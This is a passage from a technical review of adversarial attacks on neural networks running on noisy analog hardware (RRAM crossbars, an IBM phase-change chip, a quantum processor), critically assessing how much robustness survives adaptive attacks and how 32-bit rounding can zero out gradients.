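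Shang, Jung and colleagues (2022) improved on the first version of VADER in *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator*. The first version had simplified the errors by fixing each faulty weight at the largest or smallest value in its layer. Shang and colleagues also simulated smaller variations, and they spread the perturbation over more pixels, changing each one less. The new version fooled an MNIST network more effectively without increasing the total change to the image.

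How well such an attack carries over to other chips depends on how much the chips differ. Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*, deliberately increased the differences. They simulated converters whose errors are fixed at manufacture and retrained the weights on each chip to compensate. They used an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification. The table gives one chip's accuracy, in percent, on images computed in three other places. The network is VGG-8, trained on CIFAR-10.

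| Converter errors | Original digital network | Digital copy of this chip's retrained weights | Another chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 73.95 | 83.43 | 62.10 |
| Second largest | 75.12 | 78.78 | 64.80 |
| Third largest | 74.10 | 65.73 | 65.10 |
| Smallest | 74.40 | 51.22 | 64.30 |

The other chip's accuracy fell to 0% on these images, so the retraining did not protect a chip that the attacker could measure. For the largest converter errors, stealing this chip's weights produced the weakest of the three attacks. Those weights compensated for the chip's errors, so without the errors the network's clean accuracy dropped from 89.39% to 74.75%.

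Huang and colleagues present the remaining accuracy as a defence against an attacker who owns one chip and targets others. This defence is probably weaker than it appears in the table, because attacks that look for the smallest change needed to fool a network transfer poorly. The attacker also built the images using only one chip. Someone who bought several could look for images that fool all of them, which would be more likely to fool the next one, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues tried this.

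### What counts as success on a random system?

An attack on a noisy chip may succeed on some passes and fail on others. If an image causes an error on 20% of passes and the passes are independent, the probability of at least one error in ten passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The chip's accuracy on this image is therefore 80% if each pass is scored separately, but about 11% if all ten passes must be correct.

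An attacker can resubmit the same image until the chip misclassifies it once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". The attack is realistic when attempts take little effort and carry little risk. If the chip classifies an image correctly with probability p on each pass, the probability that it does so all N times is pᴺ. For a network without randomness, p is either 0 or 1, so repetition changes nothing.

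Average accuracy doesn't show whether the same images are misclassified on every pass or different ones each time. Suppose two chips each score 80% under attack. One always misclassifies the same fifth of the images, so it still classifies 80% correctly on all ten tries. The other misclassifies each image at random on a fifth of its passes, so it classifies only about 11% correctly on all ten tries. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that evaluations that test each image only once understate the risk from resubmission.

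If the chip misclassifies a clean image on 5% of passes, it will misclassify that image at least once in ten passes with probability 0.40. An evaluator who counts any error in ten passes as a successful attack should therefore also run each clean image ten times, to show how much the perturbation raises the error rate.

A chip's owner can reduce the risk by running each image several times and taking a majority vote. With five independent passes per vote, an image that fails on 20% of passes fails on only 5.8% of votes, and the probability of at least one wrong decision in ten tries falls from 0.89 to 0.45. Each decision then takes five passes instead of one. Voting raises the failure rate for images that fail on more than half of passes, for example from 60% per pass to 68% per vote. Slow fluctuations make repetition less useful to both the owner and the attacker, because passes run in quick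 succession then tend to give the same answer.

Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated tries affect randomized smoothing, a software defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. With repeated tries, the defence was less robust when it drew new noise each time than when it reused the same noise, even with the usual 100 copies per vote.

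Lucas and colleagues go further and argue that randomness contributes little to robustness, so designers should avoid it. Their evidence on DiffPure is mixed. Under the PGD variant from AutoAttack, accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when alternating between two noise patterns, and 67% with one fixed pattern. They emphasize that the fixed version keeps 76% of the robustness. But the attack was probably weak, given the later result of 45.83%, and judging by the 16.8% that Liu and Wei cite, fixed noise seems to leave much less protection against a strong attack.

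Fixed noise protects better than random noise against repeated tries, but worse against an attacker who can learn the noise. If failures under random noise were spread evenly over images, accuracy would fall from 88% on one try to 60% after four, below the 67% under fixed noise. If the same images failed every time, accuracy would stay at 88%. A chip's owner cannot choose freely between the two kinds of noise, since a chip has both programming noise, which is fixed, and read noise, which changes from pass to pass.

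An evaluator can still fix the noise in an emulator, and Lucas and colleagues recommend testing any random defence this way. The evaluator can then search a grid of points in a one- to six-dimensional slice of the image space and compare the result with PGD in the same slice, a check that fresh noise would spoil. On an ordinary network, PGD with 20 restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On k-Winners-Take-All, a defence known to obfuscate gradients, it found 91%, compared with 95% for the grid. The slices cover very little of the space, so finding no adversarial example in them doesn't show that an image is safe.

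## How much robustness did simulated crossbars keep once the attack was adapted?

Roy and colleagues attacked the same emulated crossbar with and without knowledge of the hardware, so their results show how much of its apparent robustness depended on the attacker not knowing the hardware. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a 32-layer one on CIFAR-100 and an 18-layer one on ImageNet, and added no defence. Every PGD attack took 30 steps. The emulator has no read noise, so the attacker had no noise to average out.

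They ran the white-box attack with a matching emulator only against the most distorted of their three crossbars (non-ideality factor 0.26). The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The last column gives the share of the crossbar's gain over the digital copy that disappeared when the attack used the hardware.

| Data set and budget | Digital copy | Crossbar, non-adaptive | Crossbar, hardware-in-the-loop | Gain that disappeared |
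|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 19.64 | 54.98 | 28.84 | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.51 | 17.22 | 1.87 | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, 1/255 | 5.78 | 28.47 | 9.73 | 83% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.40 | 10.30 | 0.80 | 96% |

On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, adapting the attack shrank the gain from 35.34 points to 9.20. On ImageNet, the remaining gain was eight correct images out of 1,000 instead of four, which could easily be chance.

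The crossbar also misclassified more clean images than the digital copy, but correcting for this changes the results little. Of the clean CIFAR-10 images that each platform classified correctly, the digital copy still classified 21% correctly under attack, while the crossbar classified 62% correctly under the non-adaptive attack and 33% under the adaptive one. By this measure, the adaptive attack removed 72% of the crossbar's robustness gain on CIFAR-10 and 78% on CIFAR-100.

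### Is the remaining gain real?

Roy and colleagues conclude that the errors help even against an attacker with full knowledge of the hardware, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. PGD used exact gradients on the digital copy, while on the crossbar it used derivatives that assume ideal multiplication. Attacks with approximate gradients often need more steps, but both attacks ran for 30, so some of the 9.20 points may come from a less thorough search. Running more steps, or starting a second run from the non-adaptive images, would have been a simple way to check.

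Even if the whole gain is real, it is equivalent to only a small cut in the attacker's budget. On the digital copy, accuracy fell from 92.44% without an attack to 19.64% at a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level. If accuracy fell linearly between those points, cutting the budget by about an eighth of a level would have preserved as much accuracy as the crossbar did. If it fell exponentially, the cut would need to be about a quarter of a level.

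A comparison with stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random, also shows that a high non-adaptive score is weak evidence of robustness. When Roy and colleagues ran non-adaptive white-box PGD on CIFAR-10, pruning beat every crossbar, with 64.26% accuracy at 1/255 and 44.85% at 2/255. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 0% at about 8/255 by averaging gradients.

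### More distortion, more robustness?

Under the non-adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, accuracy rose with the crossbar's distortion, from 17.56% to 46.12% to 54.98%. Roy and colleagues say the robustness is proportional to the degree of non-ideal behaviour. That ordering no longer holds if the attacker can pick the more effective of the white-box attacks Roy and colleagues tried. The table shows the percentage accuracy left in each case.

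| Target | Better attack | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital copy | Computed on itself | 19.64 | 0.51 |
| Factor 0.07 | Computed on the digital copy | 17.56 | 0.45 |
| Factor 0.14 | Computed on the emulator with factor 0.26 | 31.78 | 2.13 |
| Factor 0.26 | Computed on the matching emulator | 28.84 | 1.87 |

The crossbar with factor 0.07 is now slightly worse than the digital copy, and the one with factor 0.14 does better than the one with factor 0.26. The 31.78% figure is probably too high because the attacker used an emulator of the wrong crossbar.

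As described earlier, the same emulator made the attack weaker against the crossbar with factor 0.07. This also happened at 2/255, where the attack left 6.98% accuracy instead of 0.45%. An evaluator who had tried only this emulator would have measured 43.45% accuracy at 1/255 and reported a gain of almost 24 points, although this crossbar provides no gain.

### Surrogates and random search

Roy and colleagues also ran the two query-based attacks described earlier, the Square Attack and PGD on surrogate networks trained to imitate the target's class scores. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255.

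| Attack | Digital copy | Factor 0.07 | Factor 0.14 | Factor 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack on the digital copy, 1,000 queries | 9.29 | 36.47 | 73.79 | 71.18 |
| Surrogates of the digital copy | 18.91 | 17.15 | 26.60 | 30.35 |
| Surrogates of the crossbar with factor 0.26 | not reported | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.27 |

In the last column, the network, crossbar and attack budget are fixed, and measured robustness ranges from 71.18% to 1.27% depending on the attack. Only the lowest figure is very informative about the network, because it means that at least 98.7% of the test images are either already misclassified or have an adversarial example within the budget.

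The adaptive surrogate attack pushed the crossbar's accuracy far below the digital baseline of 18.91%, but this doesn't necessarily mean the crossbar is weaker than the digital copy, because the attack on the crossbar was better. White-box PGD reduced the digital copy's accuracy to 0.51% at half the budget, so nearly all of the images that survived the attack using surrogates of the digital copy were also vulnerable. The surrogate attack just hadn't found the perturbations that would work on them.

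It is less clear why that attack worked better. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates trained on the crossbar's scores seem to have produced better attacks in general, not just against that crossbar. The images computed for the crossbar with factor 0.26 also reduced the accuracy of the crossbar with factor 0.07 to 1.95%, although the latter behaves much more like the digital copy. Training on the crossbar's own scores should give the surrogates more accurate gradients for it, and this attack, unlike the white-box one, needs no ideal stand-in for the hardware's derivative. But the digital copy's surrogates had the same advantages against the digital copy and still left it with 18.91% accuracy. The crossbar's errors may have made the scores less extreme and the surrogates' loss smoother, which would help the images transfer.

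The CIFAR-100 results suggest the opposite. Attack images made with surrogates of the crossbar with factor 0.26 lowered that crossbar's accuracy from 12.59% to 2.17%. They left the crossbar with factor 0.07 at 8.54%, slightly above the 8.03% from surrogates of the digital copy. So matching the hardware mattered on CIFAR-100 but hardly at all on the other data set. Running the same images on the digital copy would have separated the two effects.

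The adaptive and non-adaptive Square Attack results are harder to compare. The adaptive version used 30 queries per image instead of 1,000, twice the perturbation budget, and a tenth of the test images, so the difference between the two results is not meaningful.

When the attacker queried each platform directly, 30 queries of the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 67.50% on the digital copy and 66.60% on the crossbar with factor 0.14. Roy and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attack is as strong as the baseline. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether the crossbar would slow down a longer search. The Square Attack starts with random stripes that use no information about the target, and after only 30 queries much of the damage may still come from those stripes, which would probably harm both platforms about equally.

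A run with 1,000 queries to the crossbar at 4/255 would show how much of the 73.79% remains, since some of it is probably due to early stopping on the digital copy. The surrogate attack has already reduced the same crossbar to 1.45% at this budget, so the only open question is how well the hardware resists an attacker who relies on random search.

### Adversarially trained networks

Few people would rely on the chip alone to protect a network, so Tao and colleagues combined crossbars with adversarial training. They report gains of 5 to 10 points under PGD when the attack's budget exceeds the one used in training. They used only non-adaptive attacks, although Roy was a coauthor and they note that hardware-in-the-loop attacks had greatly reduced the earlier gains.

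A non-adaptive attack uses exact gradients for the digital copy but wrong ones for the crossbar, so it overstates the crossbar's accuracy more than the digital copy's. The losses Tao and colleagues report are therefore more reliable than the gains. When they trained and attacked a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the crossbar with factor 0.26 was 3.16 points less accurate than the digital copy. An attacker who knows the crossbar can only widen that gap, provided they use whichever of the adaptive and non-adaptive attacks works better. At 8/255, the same crossbar was 11.59 points more accurate, but an adaptive attack could shrink or reverse that gain.

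If the adaptive attack removed 74% of the gain, as it did in Roy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test at 1/255, about 3 points would be left. This is only a rough guess, because adversarial training changes both the gradients and the size of the hardware error and could make the proportion quite different.

The gains also came with a large loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the crossbar with factor 0.26 raised the accuracy of a network trained at 2/255 from 7.73% to 14.52% under PGD at 8/255, but lowered its clean accuracy from 59.81% to 45.55%.

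Tao and colleagues conclude from these results that a designer could train a network with a smaller budget, which preserves more clean accuracy, and rely on the crossbar for the rest of the robustness. On CIFAR-100, under PGD attacks of up to 6/255, the network trained at 2/255 did at least as well on this crossbar as those trained at larger budgets.

Whether the rule holds depends heavily on the attack. The next table gives the accuracy (in percent) of two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, first on the digital copy and then on the crossbar with factor 0.14.

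| Training budget | Square Attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 57.14 → 67.26 | 16.20 → 24.12 |
| 6/255 | 58.77 → 63.40 | 37.69 → 41.31 |

Under the Square Attack, moving to the crossbar reverses the ranking and puts the lightly trained network ahead. Under PGD, which is also non-adaptive but plainly stronger here, the same network is 17 points behind. A designer who relied on the Square Attack results would pick the network that is much easier to break, even with an attack that isn't adapted to the hardware.

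### Later simulated studies

Researchers have since moved from studying whether hardware errors protect a network to training networks that tolerate them. The attacks vary so much that the results are hard to compare.

Cherupally et al. (2022), in *Improving the accuracy and robustness of RRAM-based in-memory computing*, trained networks for chips with resistive memory (RRAM). An abstract of a talk on this work, in Purdue University's *Task 005*, describes the attack as PGD on a black-box substitute model and reports an improvement of up to 10.5% in CIFAR-10 accuracy over conventional networks. Such a result depends on what the substitute learned from. In Roy and colleagues' tests, the most distorted crossbar kept 30.35% accuracy when the substitutes learned from the digital copy, but only 1.27% when they learned from the crossbar itself.

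Paudel, Pentsos and Tragoudas likewise report in *On the Resiliency of an Analog Memristive Architecture against Adversarial Attacks* that an analog design resisted attacks better than its software version. Such a comparison alone cannot distinguish real robustness from an attack that transferred badly.

Other groups found that hardware made networks easier to attack. Lv and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network before introducing their hardware-aware attack. Accuracy on adversarial images was 49.68% on a GPU and 30.90% on simulated RRAM, and they conclude that device variation harms robustness. But clean accuracy rose from 85.11% to 91.13%, which random weight errors are unlikely to cause. A likelier cause is the extra training they used to make the network tolerate variation. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so the extra training may have partly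 undone it, raising clean accuracy and lowering robustness. To isolate the hardware's effect, they needed to run the retrained network on the GPU as well.

Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2023) reported the largest drop. Their paper, *XploreNAS*, presents a method that searches for network designs suited to noisy crossbars. They simulated device variation as a random error with a standard deviation of 35% and attacked with white-box PGD at 8/255. A network made robust purely in software had 52–56% accuracy under attack on digital hardware. On 64×64 crossbars, this fell to about 14% under 20 steps of PGD.

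This attack was probably better adapted than Roy and colleagues'. The simulation writes the noisy weights into an ordinary software model, so PGD can compute the noisy model's exact gradients. The search procedure generates its training attacks this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also call the test attacks white-box, which suggests they used the same method, though they don't say so explicitly.

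The drop still doesn't measure adversarial robustness alone. With errors of 35% in its weights, the software-trained network may have been misclassifying many clean images. Their table of clean accuracies on crossbars leaves that network out, and two steps of PGD were enough to bring its accuracy down to about 20%.

Their own network did better, with a clean accuracy of 84.32% and about 74% under two steps of PGD, but its accuracy fell to about 27% under 20 steps. The step size was 2/255, so two steps could move a pixel by at most 4/255 from its random starting point, or half the budget. The two-step attack made the network look almost three times as robust as the 20-step attack did. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, they report only two-step and five-step attacks because stronger ones reduced every network to random guessing.

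A version of the network trained for three crossbar sizes at once scored another 15 to 16 points higher under a 20-step attack. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute this to updating the weights three times for each batch of images, once per crossbar size. That also triples the amount of training, so a comparison with a network trained equally long for a single size would show how much the variety of hardware contributed.

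These results seem to conflict with the earlier claim by Bhattacharjee and Panda that crossbar errors make networks more robust. *XploreNAS* describes adversarial security as "highly compromised" on such hardware, and cites methods that improved robustness by 10–11% by making the errors smaller. Both positions can be right in their own settings. The earlier work tested undefended networks, which have almost no robustness to lose, so anything that weakens the attack looks like a gain, while an adversarially trained network already has some accuracy under attack, which the errors can destroy.

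*Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that training on simulated hardware errors significantly improves robustness, even with limited knowledge of the errors the network will encounter in use. Because this training changes the network's weights, some of the benefit could survive an adaptive attack, and could even appear on a digital computer without those errors. Attacking the trained network both on exact hardware and on an emulator that matches the memristive hardware would test this.

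Lammie and colleagues used the same model of their phase-change chip to compute attacks and to score them, so the attacker's emulator matched the target. They still measured more robustness than on digital hardware. Their model includes random noise, which Roy and colleagues' crossbars lack.

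## What did attacks on a real analog chip show?

Lammie and colleagues at IBM attacked a network running on a physical analog chip as well as in simulation. They released the work as a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature Communications* published it in 2025. In conference slides, coauthor Manuel Le Gallo calls it "experimental proof" that networks are inherently more robust on analog hardware than on digital hardware. The chip resisted the attacks they tried better than the digital platforms did, but it is less clear how much of that advantage a better attack would have removed.

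### Five platforms, one of them physical

The IBM HERMES Project Chip has 64 cores, each with a 256 × 256 crossbar, so it can hold about 4.2 million weights. Each crossbar cell contains four phase-change memory devices. The chip performed the matrix multiplications of a small ResNet that classified CIFAR-10 images, and all other operations ran in floating-point arithmetic.

Before deployment, the group retrained the network with random errors in its weights so that it would tolerate the chip's noise. The errors' standard deviation, 0.08, came from hardware measurements. The table shows the five platforms and where the attacks in the main experiment came from.

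| Platform | Description | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacks computed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Floating-point software | 88.42 | Itself |
| Retrained network | Floating-point software | 87.80 | Itself |
| Digital accelerator | Software model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 86.56 | Itself |
| Chip model | Software model of the chip, including its noise | 84.85 | Itself |
| Chip | The physical chip | 84.31 | Chip model |

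The "digital accelerator" is therefore also a simulation, and the first set of results from the physical chip used attacks computed on a model of the chip.

The chip model includes programming noise, read noise and output noise, all fitted to measurements. It treats wire resistance as a small random disturbance at the output. Wire resistance was one of the main errors in Roy and colleagues' simulated crossbars, so the two studies test largely different sources of robustness.

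### Attacks computed on the chip model

Lammie and colleagues used PGD, the Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes only one or a few pixels and needs no gradients. For each attack, they varied the number of steps and the size of the change, then plotted the success rate along a diagonal on which both increase together. They chose the largest settings by looking at the altered images and stopping before the correct label changed.

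In all three attacks, the original network was the easiest to attack, followed by the retrained network and the digital accelerator, and the physical chip was the hardest. The retrained network is a better baseline than the original because it separates the effect of the training from that of the chip. Attacks computed on a model of the chip succeeded about as often on the chip as on the model.

At each step down the table, robustness rose and clean accuracy fell. An attack's success rate can fall simply because the hardware already misclassifies the most fragile images. Lammie and colleagues argue that their measure hardly depends on accuracy. The success rate of a two-step PGD attack stayed between 85% and 87% as the original network's accuracy rose from 64.46% to 88.39% during training. But hardware noise may not affect the same images that a half-trained network gets wrong.

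A rough calculation shows that the chip's lower clean accuracy cannot explain a large gap in attack success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of the images that the digital accelerator classifies correctly, leaving 43.28% of all test images correctly classified. The chip's clean accuracy is 2.25 points lower than the accelerator's. Even if all the additional images that the chip misclassifies without an attack were vulnerable, the success rate on the chip would fall only from 50% to 48.7%.

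Noise also biases the measure in the other direction, making the chip look slightly less robust than it is. The group ran the clean and altered versions of each image through the chip one after the other, and counted a success when the chip got the clean one right and the altered one wrong. If noise alone causes an error on 10% of passes for an image, a harmless change to it will appear to succeed nearly 10% of the time.

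### Attacks with the chip in the loop

In a separate experiment, the attacker had full access to the chip and ran PGD and OnePixel on 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. For PGD, the backward pass used the estimates of the chip's weights described earlier.

These attacks worked better on the chip than attacks computed on the model of the chip, so access to the chip itself helped. They were also slightly more effective than attacks both computed and tested on the model. But the digital accelerator was still easier to attack than the chip.

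The preprint reports the chip's success rates only as curves, and small differences between them may reflect sampling error. About 843 of the 1,000 images would be classified correctly without an attack, so a success rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way at 95% confidence. The ten repetitions of each evaluation measure variation between passes, not this error. Sampling error matters less for comparisons between platforms, because the group used the same images throughout.

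### Which noise made the attacks fail?

To find the source of the robustness, Lammie and colleagues modified the chip model to contain only one kind of random noise at a time. The noise was either in the weights or at the crossbar outputs, and either fixed or redrawn on each pass. They adjusted each kind until it lowered average clean accuracy by the same amount, then ran PGD on the versions with a 5% drop.

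Output noise gave more protection than weight noise. When the group mixed the two and kept the 5% drop constant, the attack success rate rose roughly in line with the share of weight noise. Weight noise alone needed a standard deviation of at least 0.125 to match the chip's robustness, well above the 0.08 used in retraining. Output noise therefore probably accounts for much of the chip's advantage. Rounding and the model's other deterministic errors made little difference.

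They suggest that output noise protects better because its size doesn't depend on the input. Wrong gradients are not an obvious explanation, because a layer that computes y = Wx + n, where n is output noise, still has the derivative W with respect to x. Weight noise changes that derivative directly. Output noise can still disturb the gradient of the whole network by switching neurons on or off in later layers. Retraining may also have affected the ranking, because it exposed the network specifically to random weight errors.

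The other, more surprising finding is that fixed noise protected the network as well as fresh noise did. The group concludes that it matters little whether the noise is fixed or fresh. But a network with only fixed noise is deterministic. Fixed output noise, for example, just adds a constant to each output, as a bias would. An attacker with the exact model should be able to follow its gradient as easily as that of any other deterministic network.

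The likely explanation is that the attacker had the wrong fixed noise. Lammie and colleagues state that the model draws fixed noise only once, but they don't say whether they drew it again between computing an attack and scoring it. Their test of clean accuracy suggests that they did. Over 1,000 repetitions, accuracy varied more with fixed noise than with fresh noise. If the fixed noise had stayed the same, a model with no other randomness would have given the same accuracy every time, so each repetition must have used a new draw.

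If the ten repetitions of the attack test worked the same way, the group computed the attack images on one simulated chip and scored them mostly on others. Fixed noise would then protect the network just as fresh noise does, because the attacker never saw the errors present during scoring. This would also explain why attacks transferred from the chip model to the real chip with little loss, since the attacker wouldn't know the chip's particular errors in either test.

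The result would then be weak evidence of how well the network resists an attacker who can measure the device. On a physical chip, programming errors stay the same between computing an attack and scoring it, apart from drift. To test whether fixed noise protects a network, the group would need to compute and score each attack with the same noise draw.

### Would a better attack have closed the gap?

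The preprint does not describe averaging gradients over repeated passes. The hardware-in-the-loop attack averaged out some noise indirectly, because it estimated each weight from 2,000 measurements. But the layer inputs and final scores used in the backward pass came from a single noisy pass, so the gradient could still point the wrong way. PGD on the digital accelerator did not have this problem. The gap between the two platforms is therefore partly due to gradient noise that the attacker could have reduced with more passes.

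That handicap can be large. When Popovic and colleagues tested a software defence that injects noise, averaging 25 passes per step lowered accuracy under PGD by another 12 to 16 points. The IBM chip has a different mix of noise, so these figures don't predict the result there.

The diagonal through the attack settings pairs small budgets with few steps, which makes the problem worse at small budgets. In the earlier example of a noisy gradient, each sign was right 58% of the time, the step size was 2/255 and the budget was 8/255. After four steps, a pixel would move in the right direction by 16% of the budget on average, compared with 47% after many steps. Without noise, it would move by the whole budget in four steps. A short attack thus makes a noisy chip look more robust than a long attack with the same budget does.

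A fairer comparison would hold the attack size fixed and add steps and passes until the success rate stopped rising on each platform. Lammie and colleagues varied only the number of steps and the attack size and left the other settings at their software's defaults, which may suit a deterministic network better than a noisy one.

The backward pass also used ideal derivatives. This is probably a smaller concern than the lack of averaging, because the attack used estimates of the chip's actual weights and the chip model's 8-bit converters round quite finely. The digital accelerator also has rounding steps without useful derivatives.

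The comparisons don't include PGD images computed on the retrained floating-point network, which has no noise in its gradients, and then tested on the chip. This simple attack ignores the hardware, but it can still be stronger than one that accounts for it, as it was in Bhattacharjee and Panda's PGD experiments.

### The case for real robustness

Lammie and colleagues have reasonable replies to some of these objections. They point out that OnePixel and the Square Attack don't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot weaken them, and the chip resisted both. The advantage also remained when the attacker used the chip itself for both PGD and OnePixel. If a poor gradient were the only cause, the gradient-free attacks should have worked as well on the chip as on the digital platforms.

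This argument rules out missing gradients as the whole explanation. But noise also distorts the scores that guide OnePixel and the Square Attack, and the preprint does not mention repeating queries to correct for this. The chip's advantage against these attacks, too, may therefore come partly from noise making the search less efficient.

They also stress that the chip is hard to attack in practice. A designer gets this benefit without extra hardware, but it doesn't reduce the number of adversarial examples.

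Elsewhere, the group concedes that dedicated defences may be more effective. It also expects the protection to shrink as manufacturers make analog devices more precise, and suggests that designers could deliberately keep or add certain kinds of noise. Output noise would be the natural choice because it gave the most protection for a given loss of accuracy. Before accepting that loss, a designer would want to know how much protection remains once the attacker averages over the noise.

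### Drift and larger networks in simulation

The remaining experiments used only the chip model. In one, Lammie and colleagues let the conductances drift. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.06% to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week. Robustness tended to increase over the same period, with the largest change on the first day. Some of the apparent gain may come from fragile images that no longer counted because the network misclassified them even without an attack.

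The platforms ranked in the same order of robustness with a larger image network, trained to recognize 10,000 species of plants and animals, as with the CIFAR-10 network. The chip model was the most robust under all three attacks. Its clean accuracy was 57.66%, compared with 58.27% for the digital accelerator, so the loss in clean accuracy can explain very little of the difference in robustness here.

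The group also simulated RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the chip can hold. RoBERTa read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The attack replaced parts of the text and used a similarity score to keep the meaning close to the original. It again succeeded less often on the chip model than on the digital accelerator. Without an attack, the chip model's accuracy was 81.96% and the accelerator's was 82.69%.

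Success is harder to define for attacks on text than for attacks on images. One attack changed a question about whether the reader wanted to see historic sights, museums and art galleries into "Dodo want go see see sights and tour traditional, movie?" The altered sentence no longer mentions museums or galleries, but the second sentence in the pair does, so the first may not imply the second. A model that changed its answer could therefore be right. This problem makes the success rates on every platform a poor measure of how often small changes in wording cause wrong answers.

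### Attacks on a quantum processor

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on a very different kind of noisy hardware, a quantum processor. In *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, they attacked a classifier that used 20 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, to distinguish images of handwritten Qs and Ts. They estimated the attack's gradients on the processor itself.

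The attack dealt with noisy gradients by averaging the size of each pixel's gradient over 20 images and targeting only the 15% of pixels with the largest averages, about 34 of 225. These pixels accounted for at least 90% of the total gradient size. This method skips pixels whose gradients are mostly noise and needs only about a seventh as many gradient measurements. An attacker could try the same approach on an analog chip.

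Zhang and colleagues also compared their attack with a mathematical lower bound on the change needed for an error:

R = ½ (√p₁ − √p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the correct and the other class, and R measures the distance between quantum states on a scale from 0 to 1. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the bound is 0.2. For ten images of letters, the attack succeeded at a distance that was on average only 0.003 above the bound, which the group takes as evidence that the attack was nearly optimal.

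The small gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the distance was measured only on the output qubit. Any successful attack must bring that qubit to the point where both classes are equally likely, and the bound is the shortest distance to that point. Even an inefficient attack could move the qubit almost directly there while changing the image much more than necessary.

The group reports that the quantum network had a robustness score more than 64 times that of a small conventional network, and attributes this to noise that weakens gradients. The score depends on how much a perturbation changes the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities, p₁/p₂. In their noise model, noise shrinks p₁ − p₂ by a constant factor, which improves the score without changing which class is more likely.

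Suppose an attack changes the difference between the two class probabilities from 0.8 to −0.1, and noise halves both values to 0.4 and −0.05. The change in log-odds falls by about 60%, so the network gets a better robustness score, but the attack still changes the answer. Under this noise model, every adversarial example for the noiseless network also fools the noisy one, provided the processor repeats the measurement often enough to tell which class is more likely.

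As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues compare a score of about 0.33 for an adversarially trained network on the processor with scores between 0.04 and 0.105 in noiseless quantum simulations. With ordinary training, the network on the processor scored 0.0089, lower than any simulated network. The simulations used three qubits and the processor used 20, so neither comparison isolates the effect of noise.

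## Can ordinary digital processors mislead an evaluation in the same way?

An ordinary processor rounds each 32-bit result by less than one part in ten million, whereas the currents in Roy and colleagues' worst crossbar were off by about a quarter. The processor's rounding errors rarely change a network's answer, but they can stop a gradient-based attack completely, because the usual loss depends on numbers so small that the processor rounds them to zero.

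### How 32-bit arithmetic removes a gradient

Cross-entropy loss first converts the network's logits (its raw class scores) into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 110. The probability of the wrong class is then about exp(−110), or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the processor stores a zero, and the correct class gets a probability of exactly 1.

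The backward pass starts from these probabilities, with 1 subtracted from that of the correct class, so here it starts from zero for both classes. The gradient is then zero at every pixel, and PGD leaves the image unchanged even if a permitted change could close the gap.

The gradient becomes wrong long before it becomes zero. At a logit gap of about 17, the correct class's probability rounds to 1 and its entry in the gradient becomes zero, while the wrong class's entry stays nonzero until the gap reaches about 104. Between those two gaps, the attack tries to raise the wrong logit without accounting for the correct one. If brightening a pixel raises the correct logit by 3 and the wrong one by 1, it widens the gap by 2, so the attacker should darken that pixel. The rounded gradient includes only the rise of 1, so PGD brightens it.

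One remedy is to maximize the wrong logit minus the correct one, without using probabilities. The gradient is then +1 for the wrong logit and −1 for the correct one, however large the gap between them. Another remedy is to use 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent exp(−110) and keeps the wrong class's probability above zero up to a gap of about 744.

Defensive distillation, an early software defence, is a historical example. It trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then removes the division when the network is in use. If T is 100 and training produces a gap of 2 between logits after the division, the gap in use is 200, and exp(−200) is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The defence resisted early gradient attacks but failed against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which computes its loss from the logits.

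### Ballot readers that no attack could fool

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found zero gradients in networks that had no defence. They trained six classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a US ballot. Clear marks and blanks are easy to tell apart, and most of the classifiers got more than 99.9% of them right. Training on such an easy task can keep widening the gap between the logits. When they attacked a ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles, the gradient was zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 test images. A linear classifier trained on the same images never had a zero gradient.

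Mahmood and colleagues trace the zeros to 32-bit arithmetic on Nvidia GPUs and work through one image with logits of 49.218 and −48.582. The gap is 97.8, so the wrong class's probability is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. They report it as zero, although a 32-bit number can hold this value with few accurate digits. A system that replaces such tiny numbers with zero to save time would produce that result. The researchers also suspect TensorFloat-32, a shorter format that these GPUs use for speed. It stores numbers less precisely than the 32-bit format but covers the same range, so it may change the logits slightly without changing the gap at which a probability becomes zero.

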